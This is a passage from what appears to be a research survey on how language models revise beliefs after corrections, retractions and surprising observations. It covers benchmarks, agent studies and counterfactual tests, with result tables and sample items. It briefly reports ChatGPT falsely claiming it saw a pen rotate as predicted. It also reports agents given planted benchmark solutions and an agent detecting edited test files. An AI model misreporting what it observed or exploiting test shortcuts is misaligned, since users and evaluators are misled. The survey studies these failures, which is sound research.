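The belief-tracking prompt instructed the models to keep a set of valid evidence, recheck every hypothesis on each turn, and restore hypotheses when the evidence against them was withdrawn. This is the right procedure, but the prompt made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Its failed updates on rules rose from 60% to 69%, although with 100 test items that could be chance. Qwen2.5-7B improved more on some measures. Its failed stays on circuits fell from 99% to 48%, but its failed updates there fell only from 98% to 88%.

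Reinforcement learning helped far more. In this kind of training, the model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Xu and colleagues scored each list by its overlap with the correct one:

score = (hypotheses on both lists) / (hypotheses on either list)

Suppose the correct list has four rules and the model names three of them plus one wrong rule. Three rules are on both lists and five are on at least one, so the overlap score is 0.6. Giving credit only for perfect lists worked less well. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on rules, its average failure rate across all six measures was 31% with the all-or-nothing score and 18% with the overlap score.

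Training on the rules task alone also cut failed updates on the circuits task from 63% to 21%. The trained models were better at ignoring irrelevant remarks too, although the training examples contained none. The tests used different rules and faults from the training, so the models hadn't memorised the answers. However, in both tasks the model has to list every hypothesis that fits the current evidence, using the same format. The results don't show that the training would help a model revise a diagnosis in ordinary conversation.

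Xu and colleagues also looked at what goes wrong in untrained models. The models failed more often when more turns separated the flawed evidence from its correction. When the researchers asked a model to rank all the hypotheses, those that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. Sometimes the model ranked a correct hypothesis first but still left it off its list.

They then took the average difference between the activations of a trained and an untrained model and added it to the untrained model's activations. In rule discovery, this cut failed updates by 92% on cases where only the trained model had been right. That figure is probably too high because they chose the best layer and strength on the same cases. The same settings cut failed updates by 24% on the circuits task, which still suggests that the two tasks share something inside the model.

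### When the answer should stay the same

Corrections in BeliefTrack's update test always change the correct answer (answer-changing), but in real use they often leave it the same (answer-preserving). Both terms refer to the correct answer, regardless of what the model has said. For example, a doctor may discount one faulty blood test and still have two others that support the same diagnosis, so that correction is answer-preserving.

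*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* compares the two kinds directly. In its simplest task, the model is given three candidates and must choose the one with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. The model is told that B has priority, and it chooses B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The correct answer is now the candidate with the highest score, which may still be B.

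Ten open models chose correctly almost every time before the withdrawal. Afterwards, when they had to answer directly, they averaged 93.1% on cases where the withdrawal changed the correct answer but only 46.7% on cases where it didn't.

| Model | Should stay, direct answer | Should change, direct answer | Should stay, brief reasoning | Should change, brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
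| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 87.5% | 13.4% | 99.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
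| Average | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |

The models varied widely around the average. Qwen3-32B hardly made a mistake, while the smaller Qwen3-14B abandoned the right answer in five cases out of six. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since the even smaller Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3-14B. All ten are small or mid-sized open models, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

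In one case, S has priority and a score of 837, while X scores 774 and U scores 701. After the withdrawal, Gemma 3 27B correctly writes that the highest score now decides, but picks X because it "has the highest score at 774". This written reason suggests that the error arises because the model discards S along with S's priority.

The word "withdraw" may have encouraged models to drop candidate S rather than the statement "S has priority", since candidates can withdraw from contests. Repeating the task with "disregard" instead would test this. Dropping the candidate is still a misreading, because the instruction names the exact statement to withdraw.

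### Two crude rules that each pass half the test

In the answer-changing version of the same case, S and X swap scores, and X becomes the right answer. A model that wrongly removes S still picks X, so the tester marks it correct. More generally, a model can get half the cases right by following either of two crude rules, without properly weighing the remaining evidence.

| What the model does after the withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change |
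|---|---|---|
| Repeats its old answer | 100% | 0% |
| Drops the candidate who lost priority and picks the best of the rest | 0% | 100% |
| Compares all three scores | 100% | 100% |

OLMo-3-7B fits the second row almost perfectly. On a benchmark with only answer-changing cases, it would have scored 98.9% and ranked above Llama 3.1 8B, which handles both kinds of case well. Those scores would not have revealed the problem. A benchmark with only answer-preserving cases would instead give high scores to models that keep their answers even when they should change them.

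Pairing the two kinds goes back at least to Belief-R, a dataset that Wilie and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Belief Revision* (not the critique of AGM with the same title). Belief-R adds evidence instead of withdrawing it. In one example, the prompt says that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The model concludes that she will study late. A third statement then says either that she will study late if the library stays open, or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. The first should make the model less confident in its conclusion, because the library might be closed. The second only gives another reason to study, so the conclusion should stay the same.

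Wilie and colleagues averaged the accuracies on the two kinds of item. None of the roughly 30 models they tested averaged much above 50%, a score a model could get by never changing its answer. Most of the smaller open models did behave that way and made almost no correct updates. Among models that did update, those better at updating tended to be worse at keeping answers that shouldn't change. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much.

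The low scores on updating could also come from models taking the question literally. It asks what must follow if the statements are true, and by strict logic she must study late in both versions. "If the library stays open, she will study late" doesn't mean that she won't if it closes. The expected answer depends on common sense, and Wilie and colleagues settled it by majority vote, keeping items on which at least four of five people agreed. A model that followed strict logic would score zero on updating without making a logical mistake. Withdrawing a statement under an explicit rule avoids this ambiguity.

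### Logic and location puzzles

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* repeated the comparison on three older reasoning benchmarks. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and identifies where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it judges whether a statement follows from a set of premises, answering true, false or unknown. The figures are averages over the same ten models.

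| Task | Correct before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, brief reasoning | Should change, brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The pattern in FOLIO looks like the one in the candidate task, but the design of the cases affects how to interpret it. The right answer in every answer-changing case is "unknown", and the models were more accurate on these cases than on the original questions. That would be strange if they were solving the puzzles afresh, and makes more sense if a withdrawal simply pushes them towards "unknown". Also, the answer-preserving cases don't always involve a second line of support. In the sample item, the premises are that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that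 Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna doesn't affect the proof that Milo is an animal.

ProofWriter is a stricter test of surviving support, because each answer-preserving case leaves at least one complete proof in place. One case states that the bald eagle is blue, that it is big, and that if it is big then it is blue. Withdrawing the first statement doesn't change the answer, because the other two still imply that the eagle is blue. All five models that explained their answers to this case got it wrong. Qwen3-14B wrote that no remaining rule or fact asserted that the eagle was blue. The researchers picked this case because so many models failed it, so it isn't typical.

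When the rule about big eagles was withdrawn too, the right answer became "unknown", but three of the five models answered "false". They should have given up the belief without adopting its opposite, a change that AGM theory calls contraction.

The ProofWriter averages are weaker evidence about revision than the results of the candidate task. The models answered only 53% of the original questions correctly, and the scores after the withdrawal include the cases they had already got wrong. In the candidate task, nearly every first answer was right, so earlier mistakes can't explain the drop to 46.7%.

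bAbI is the exception. There, models that answered directly were slightly worse when the answer should change. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the second report should put her back in the kitchen. The model has to find an older location, and can't get by with "unknown" or by dropping a candidate. A withdrawal therefore doesn't always make models give up too much.

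### Attempts to fix the failure

Brief written reasoning raised the average score on answer-preserving cases in all four tasks, by between 13 and 28 percentage points. In the candidate task, it nearly eliminated errors on these cases for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B but did little for Mistral-7B. Gemma 3 4B became more likely to keep its original answer, even when it should have changed it. Its score rose from 62% to 98% on answer-preserving cases but fell from 56% to 43% on answer-changing cases, so a test of only the answer-preserving cases would have shown a large improvement and missed the decline.

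The researchers tested several explicit instructions on five of the models, including "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred," but these helped only slightly. Telling models to judge by the remaining evidence improved direct answers on answer-preserving cases by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful and accurate. In the candidate task, where the gains were largest, the specific instruction added 8.6 points and the general advice added 7.0, so most of that gain apparently had little to do with explaining what a withdrawal means.

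Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, worked well on the task it covered. After training on 1,000 examples, all five models scored at least 98.8% on both kinds of case in the candidate task. Training on examples from each of the three other benchmarks raised answer-preserving accuracy on that benchmark by an average of 32 to 53 points.

Little of this carried over. Training on the candidate task raised answer-preserving accuracy by only 6 points in FOLIO, 2 in ProofWriter and 6 in bAbI, and it lowered answer-changing accuracy in FOLIO by 4 points. The models may have learned how to treat a withdrawn priority instead of withdrawn evidence in general. This transfer looks less promising than BeliefTrack's, but the two experiments differ in several ways. BeliefTrack's tasks share an answer format, and its training rewarded a complete list of surviving hypotheses. The candidate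 task trains the model only to name a person, not to explain the choice.

The researchers also tried to find out which part of the transcript the models were using. They blocked the last position of the prompt, from which a model predicts the first token of its answer, from attending to either the original evidence or the model's previous answer. In the candidate task, blocking the evidence lowered answer-preserving accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the previous answer changed it by less than one point. This suggests that the previous answer wasn't the main source of errors in that task, which is consistent with the models abandoning it. In FOLIO, neither block changed the average much. In bAbI, blocking both lowered accuracy by 37 to 39 points.

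These results are weak evidence about the cause. Earlier positions in the prompt could still read everything and pass the information on, and so could the tokens the model wrote after the first. The researchers also generated the first answers separately for the blocked and unblocked runs, so part of each difference may come from those answers rather than from the blocking.

### The same model can err both ways

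Small models also make the opposite mistake of keeping answers they should change. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) builds short tests from FOLIO and ProofWriter in which one edit adds a supporting premise, adds a contrary fact, removes a needed premise, or adds something irrelevant. The inertia rate, which is the share of cases where a model kept an answer that should have changed, was 60% for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Neither ever changed an answer that should have stayed. Phi-4-mini, which is about the same size as Qwen3-4B, kept an outdated answer 20% of the time and changed a correct one 10% of the time.

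With 20 or 30 items per model, these percentages are rough. Removing a premise always makes "uncertain" the right answer, so the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, got every removal right by answering "uncertain" to everything after the edit. Dhanda noticed this and reported the rate of "uncertain" answers separately. The answer should stay the same only when irrelevant information is added, so no item tests whether a model keeps a conclusion that has lost one of two supports.

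Both studies tested Qwen3-4B. In Dhanda's test, it got none of the ProofWriter removals right. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, it was right on only 15% of answer-changing cases from ProofWriter, though some of its wrong answers there may have been "false" rather than the old answer. Yet it was right on 91% of such cases from FOLIO, and in the candidate task it gave up a correct answer 71% of the time. The model therefore doesn't consistently keep or abandon its answers. To measure how a model handles withdrawn evidence, testers need cases where the answer should change and cases where it shouldn't in each type of task, and should report the two scores separately.

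## Surprises in simulated worlds, tools and scientific work

In the correction tests, models received a message that an earlier answer was wrong. Tool-using agents seldom get such a message. They choose each action after reading the output of the last one, often for dozens of steps, and have to notice for themselves when a result contradicts their expectations. Tests in these settings can catch a model that reads the evidence and then ignores it, but they also make it harder to determine what the right revision would have been.

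### Belief inertia in a simulated household

ALFWorld is a household simulated in text. An agent told to put a clean knife on the countertop might walk to a table, read a list of objects that includes a knife, write that it still needs to find a knife, and go to search a drawer. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this observational neglect. Among agents trained on expert runs, 77% of failed runs contained such a lapse, compared with 7% of successful ones. The figures were 70% and 7% for those trained with reinforcement learning, and 20% and 10% for untrained agents. Failed runs usually last longer and so have more chances for a lapse, which means some of this gap would appear even if the lapses did no harm.

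The researchers then took 100 cases of neglect and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three points: before the action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. They measured how far the model's log-odds leaned towards the right answer, after subtracting any lean that the question produced without a history. Before the action, the models leaned neither way. After it, they leaned towards the wrong answer, and the result moved them back only slightly. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. (The poker study described earlier uses the same term for something else.)

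The inertia is probably weaker than it sounds. The researchers picked cases where the model overlooked the observation in its next written thought, and in a separate check their probe agreed with the next thought 92% to 96% of the time. The wrong final reading is therefore mostly a result of how they picked the cases. The wrong beliefs were also weak. The average readings lie between about −0.4 and 0.1, and if the units are ordinary log-odds, −0.4 means 60% confidence in the wrong answer. This looks more like failing to register the observation than holding on to a firm belief.

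When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the observation, 95% of the cases stayed wrong, so a crowded transcript doesn't explain the lapses. The models could use the fact once the researchers restated it. When they added a description of the true state of the environment instead of cutting the history, the readings turned positive and more runs succeeded.

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write down what it expected to see, whether the observation matches, and a revised summary of the situation before it chooses an action. The summary then replaces the long history. The observation is already in the prompt when the model writes its "expectation", so the expectation is written in hindsight. A tester who wants to measure prediction error has to collect a forecast before showing the model the observation.

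The remedy helped most when the researchers trained small models to use it. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs, from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. For the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to write a thought before each action, success on familiar ALFWorld tasks rose from 55.7% to 56.4%, or one more task out of 140. The remedy also beat a prompt that made DeepSeek reflect several times, but only by about five tasks (49.8% to 46.3%).

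Losing track of its situation can also hurt an agent's training, because the agent learns little from the rest of the run. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, by Zou, Chen and colleagues, ends training runs at that point and gains up to 30 points across five tasks.

### Solutions left in plain view

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Cohere, placed a complete, working solution to each task in the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software), the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In AppWorld (errands done through simulated apps), it was available through a command documented as providing the complete solution.

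A run counted as having seen the solution if its name or description appeared in the agent's transcript, and as having used it if the agent ran any command that mentioned it, such as one to open the file. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw it | Used it | Used it, of runs that saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 37% | 46% |
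| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 79% | 50% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 17% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53% | 6% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A, fine-tuned | 94% | 15% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A, fine-tuned | 91% | 6% | 7% |

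Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover, even in the best configuration. Every model did so on two of the benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench only gpt-oss-120b did, while the other two models used most of the solutions they saw.

A more explicit file name didn't make gpt-oss-120b more likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench, it used the file in 8% of runs when it was called "SOLUTION.sh", and in 7% when the name identified it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first. Raising the model's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of seen solutions it used on Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46%. Giving agents a dedicated file editor made them less likely to use the solution, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

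An agent might have good reason to ignore the file. Someone who asks for a bug fix may not want the agent to copy an unexplained script, and an agent trained not to cheat might leave it alone. The researchers had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. Usually the agents never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. Written reasoning can leave out the real reason, but a second experiment also suggests that the agents often weren't ignoring the solution on purpose. When gpt-oss-120b found the solution on Terminal-Bench, a message asking it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53% of runs.

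The planted file doesn't contradict any forecast, so this experiment measures whether agents notice a useful surprise, not whether they revise a belief. Engländer and colleagues call what the agents lack "environmental curiosity". *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that maintain a predictive model of their surroundings and improve it as they act. This experiment doesn't measure whether agents do that.

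### A tool that stops working

In the scheduling test described earlier, Ye did contradict what the agents had learned. The sessions ran for 90 turns, and the group of tools that worked changed after turns 15, 40 and 65. A call to the wrong group returned only a failure notice. After turn 40, one copy of the session continued unchanged, another returned to the group that had worked at the start, and a third moved to a group that had never worked before. The table shows the share of turns on which the agent completed its task.

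| Model | No change | Back to the first group | To a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

The new group was hardest for every model. Some reluctance to try it is reasonable, because any agent that had called it before had only seen it fail. But each stretch lasted 25 turns, and once both familiar groups had stopped working, it was the only option left. Gemini still left it out on 57% of turns. Calling several groups at once helped GPT-5.5 here too, though it required extra calls.

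Ye warns against counting every wrong tool call as perseveration, because an agent can persevere with an old tool only if it had already settled on that tool. DeepSeek often committed to one group early in the session and stayed with it whether or not it worked, so some of its failures after a change had started before the change.

### Ignored evidence in laboratory tasks

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* opens with a man who asked chatbots what happens when he holds a pen in both hands and lets go of one end. They predicted that the free end would drop. He then held the pen level with one hand on live video, and ChatGPT told him it had seen the pen rotate as expected. The article mainly covers a much larger study led by the materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*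 (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes that study in full.

They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, without planting any surprises. Some tasks only required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example by choosing chemical tests to identify the ions in a mystery solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled each step of 619 runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on one another. A program could then look for patterns, such as evidence that no later step used.

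| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It ignored some evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These are percentages of runs rather than of contradictions, so a run still counts towards the 71% if every result agreed with the agent's hypothesis and there was nothing to revise. Science News reports that agents used contradictory evidence successfully "only 26 percent of the time", but the study doesn't report how many runs contained any. Agents also ignored evidence more often in the procedural tasks (82% of runs) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), but many outputs of a fixed procedure may need no response.

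The labels capture only revisions that the agent writes down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a similar gap in an agent prompted to plan its work. The agent went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a revised belief. But an agent that changes its next experiment after a bad result has responded to the evidence, even if it never says so. The labels are therefore good evidence that these agents keep poor records of their reasoning, but weaker evidence that results don't influence the agents.

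Science News says that agents built on reasoning models have not been tested on this benchmark. That seems too strong, because gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, and Engländer and colleagues varied its reasoning setting in their study.

### Biochemical experiments and over-reaction

In September 2026, Akke and colleagues reported the opposite error. They had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) choose experiments from seven published datasets. In one dataset, a recipe combines a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a concentration and a temperature, which gives 1,728 possible recipes. Each model proposed five recipes per round for ten rounds, and a program looked up the measured result of each recipe. From the second round on, the prompt listed every recipe tried so far with its result.

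Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and estimated how likely the tested model thought each ingredient was to be in the best recipe. The researchers also inferred these beliefs from the recipes the tested model proposed. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers left out one dataset because its search space didn't suit this method.

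Both martingale diagnostics indicated over-reaction in every round, even after correction for measurement noise. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds, which Akke and colleagues take as a sign that the models overwrote most of their prior beliefs at once. Prior knowledge of chemistry helped little. The full chemical description saved about one batch of experiments compared with a prompt that disguised the chemistry as a choice among cars, trees and animals, and the margin of error includes zero.

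Over-reaction may not fully explain the results, because the diagnostics also penalise a rational retreat from overconfident starting beliefs. If a model gives its favourite ligands a 60% chance of being best, and they turn out to be best only 20% of the time, even a perfect reasoner starting from those beliefs would have to retreat sharply. The disguised prompts produced the same pattern, so misplaced confidence in chemistry can't be the only cause. But a model could also be too confident in an arbitrary first guess, and it would then be right to drop that bad prior at the first step.

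The models' choices didn't match their beliefs. In 92% of the reasoning traces the models mentioned exploring, yet they kept proposing recipes close to those already listed in the prompt. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. When they removed the list and let agents built on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the agents explored more and their choices better matched their stated intention to explore, but their performance didn't clearly change.

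### How both findings can hold

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Models | How the evidence arrives | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Leong and colleagues | Small models trained for the task | One object in a description of a room | Beliefs in 100 cases picked because the model overlooked something |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three models from 2024 and 2025 | Tool outputs during a long run | Patterns in 619 runs that a model labelled |
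| Akke and colleagues | Five newer, larger models | A list of results in the prompt | Average belief changes over all rounds |

Newer models may be better at taking in evidence, but that can't be the full explanation, because GLM-4.7 over-reacted in the biochemical study but called the advertised solution in AppWorld in only 0.3% of runs.

How the evidence is presented probably matters more. In the biochemical prompts, the results are the main topic and the model only has to act on them. In the household, the knife is one item in a list, and in AppWorld the solution command appears among a dozen apps. A model can miss what it isn't looking for and still give too much weight to what the prompt emphasizes. The sampling also differs, and a set of 100 lapses can show that agents sometimes fail to revise, but not that they revise too little on average.

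The strength of the prior belief also makes a difference, as Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, show with biological data. They gave agents files recording gene activity in individual cells and edited the files so that the evidence pointed to a different answer. On ten questions about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs. When the researchers hid the gene names, this rose to 93%. In one run they had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the file, and the agent noticed that it was missing but still named it as the marker for the cells that line blood vessels. The biochemical models had no such textbook answer to fall back on. According to Akke and colleagues, they knew the general settings but apparently not the best recipes. (The contradiction in Zhang and Li's test is with the model's training, since the agent hasn't given an earlier answer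 in that run.)

Finally, a model can look stubborn even when it is revising its beliefs. In the biochemical study, the model kept proposing recipes from the same region. The belief estimates suggest that it was relying too heavily on the data, but someone who saw only the recipes might conclude that it was ignoring the data.

### Rules stored outside the model

If agents lose track of what they observe, a program could keep track for them. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stores rules of the form "if this condition holds and the agent does this, then that will happen". The system forms a new rule when an outcome is surprising or when an unknown matters for a decision. The rule can influence the agent's choices only after tests in other episodes and with other objects have supported it. The system narrows, suspends or retires the rule if it finds counterexamples,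 and it never changes the language model's weights.

In one ALFWorld example, an ordinary agent holding a mug tried to cool it with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the agent used up its 50 decisions without recovering. The full system had learned from earlier tasks with bread and lettuce that cooling only works at an open fridge, so it walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

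The main comparison is with the same system when it cannot use learned rules to guide its predictions or plans. The figures are success rates measured without a separate memory of past episodes.

| Environment | Model | No learned rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 66% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 | 45% | 76% |
| ScienceWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 64% |
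| ScienceWorld | GPT-5.4 | 53% | 71% |

In the grid game MiniGrid, the agent had to open a door, and after 20 of 40 episodes a different key began to work without the agent being told. In the easiest version, the system solved 83% of episodes before the switch and 78% after it, compared with 48% and 50% without learned rules. In the two harder versions, the system without learned rules solved almost nothing even before the switch, so its later failure is not evidence about revision. The full system went from 62% to 95% in one and from 78% to 82% in the other. Its scores before the switch include the early episodes it spent on experiments. When the researchers removed either the experiments or the learned rules, success fell to the level of the model's prior knowledge.

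In a simulated reactor laboratory, each agent had to discover a numerical law from its own measurements and use it to set the reactor. With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 hard ones, while the three other agents completed none.

These gains only roughly show where the weakness lies, though a lack of memory alone doesn't seem to explain it. On ALFWorld, a memory of past transitions raised a standard GPT-5.4 agent only from 46% to 50%, while EvoBelief without that memory reached 76%. The standard agent lacked a reliable way to turn observations into rules and apply them. But in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and MiniGrid, ordinary software applies the rules to predict what an action will do, so the language model doesn't have to take them into account. The results therefore show that a system can do much of its revising outside the model, but not that a model revises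 well once it has good notes.

EvoBelief's results also qualify a conclusion of the laboratory study. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold, the software around the model, accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and concluded that better scaffolds alone couldn't repair the agents' reasoning. But they compared two common scaffolds, neither of which kept a tested record of beliefs. EvoBelief's scaffold keeps one and made a large difference, though in environments where a program can check most outcomes.

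### Realism and the loss of a known answer

In the small games, a program could compute the exact belief that the evidence supported. In long tasks, this is only partly possible. The household simulator records where the knife is, and Ye's program records which tools work, so a tester can at least tell whether the agent's belief leans toward the right answer. For a real chemistry dataset with a few noisy results, there is no agreed figure for how far a belief should move, so Akke and colleagues had to rely on diagnostics that test for a rational pattern instead. In the laboratory study, even deciding whether an agent had ignored something was left to a language model.

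Zhang and Li edit realistic data so that the correct answer is known. For each question, they chose in advance a simple statistic that settles it, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a gene. They then made versions of the data that preserved, removed or reversed the evidence, and recomputed the statistic to confirm that each edit had worked. An agent earns credit only if it answers the original question correctly, changes or qualifies its answer when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but they also answered 83% correctly without any data, and only 41% of their answers met all three conditions.

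This method could test only 18 of the benchmark's 193 questions. A statistic could decide just 22, and in four of those the original data didn't support the official answer. The edited files can also look wrong to an expert. A biologist who found a textbook marker gene missing from a dataset might doubt the file before the textbook, so an agent that reports the problem and declines to answer should get credit, as it does under Zhang and Li's scoring. The benchmark's own scoring has no such rule, and it still awarded 77% of its credit after the evidence was gone.

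Realistic files can also contain traces of the edit. During development, one agent found an old file name in the header of a compressed file and worked out that the researchers had swapped something. Zhang and Li now pass every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program so that the versions differ only in their evidence.

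## Adding counterfactual questions and comparing the two abilities

A surprising result should change what a model expects next, and it may also show what would have happened if the model had chosen differently. A model that forecasts well but gets the counterfactual wrong can blame a good choice for a loss caused by bad luck, or fail to see that another choice would have avoided a loss. A tester can ask questions about both the next outcome and the alternative choice to find out whether models that are good at one are also good at the other.

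### Three steps to a what-if answer

The computer scientist Judea Pearl breaks counterfactual reasoning into three steps, and *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on those steps.

1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened.
2. Intervention: change one thing and keep those circumstances as they were.
3. Prediction: work out the result.

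Abduction is a belief update because it uses evidence to revise a view of something the model can't observe. Unlike in a forecast, the hidden thing may belong to only one past episode.

Suppose exactly one of two machines pays out in each round. The left machine pays with probability 0.8, so the right one pays with probability 0.2. The model has this information, plays the left machine and loses. In the next round, the right machine still pays with probability 0.2. But if the model had played it in this round, it would certainly have paid, because one machine always pays and the left one didn't.

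A model that answers 0.2 to both questions has skipped abduction, because it ignores the evidence of its loss and treats the past round as a new one. Answering 1 to both is a form of over-revision, in which the model mistakes one round's luck for a lasting change.

The correct answer depends on how the machines are linked. If they pay independently, a loss on the left is no evidence about the right machine, and 0.2 is correct both times. Suppose instead that a power cut stops both machines in one round out of ten. In the other rounds they pay independently, the left with probability 8/9 and the right with probability 2/9, which keeps the overall rates at 0.8 and 0.2. Half of all losses on the left then come from power cuts, so after a loss on the left, the chance that the right machine would have paid is half of 2/9, or about 0.11.

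| How the machines are linked | Right pays next round | Right would have paid, after a loss on the left | Right would have paid, after a win on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one pays | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shared power cuts | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A player who sees only one machine's result per round can never tell these arrangements apart, because in all of them the left machine pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%. The prompt therefore has to state how the machines are linked, or the counterfactual question has no right answer.

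In every row, the counterfactual answers average 0.2 when weighted by how often the left machine loses (20%) and wins (80%). According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), any well-defined method should give counterfactual answers whose average over individual cases equals the plain prediction for the changed action, which here is 0.2. A tester could use this rule to check a model without knowing the right answers, but a model that always answers 0.2 would pass, much as a model that never changes its belief passes the martingale tests.

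In a reversal test, the model also has to learn the rates, so a loss gives it information about both the rates and that particular round. For example, the earlier player who is 95% sure that the left machine is the 80% one should give the right machine a 23% chance of paying. After a loss on the left, the player should be 83% sure and give the right machine a 30% chance of paying next round. If the machines pay independently, 30% is also the answer to the counterfactual question of whether the right machine would have paid in the lost round. If exactly one machine pays each round, the counterfactual answer is 100%. A reversal test can show what the model has learned about the rates, but not whether it has worked out if the other machine would have paid in the round it just lost.

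### A second pick from four decks

Reflection-Bench tests counterfactual thinking with a version of the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Every card brings a fixed gain, and some also bring a loss.

| Deck | Gain | Possible loss | Chance of loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $100 | $260 | 50% | −$30 |
| BBB | $100 | $1,250 | 10% | −$25 |
| CCC | $50 | $50 | 50% | +$25 |
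| DDD | $50 | $200 | 10% | +$30 |

The model starts with $2,000 and must learn these figures by playing. In each trial it picks a deck, sees the result, and may then keep its pick or change it. Only the final pick counts. Li and colleagues argue that this chance to "turn back time" makes the model consider what else it could have done.

A player can use the second pick well without considering a counterfactual. I assume that keeping a deck means keeping the result shown, though the prompt doesn't make this entirely clear. A card without a loss leaves the player with $50 or $100, more than any deck pays on average, so the player should keep the deck. A card with a loss leaves $0 at best, so the player should change to a good deck. This strategy is win-stay, lose-shift within a single trial. Li and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's play as optimal because it kept gains and moved away from losses.

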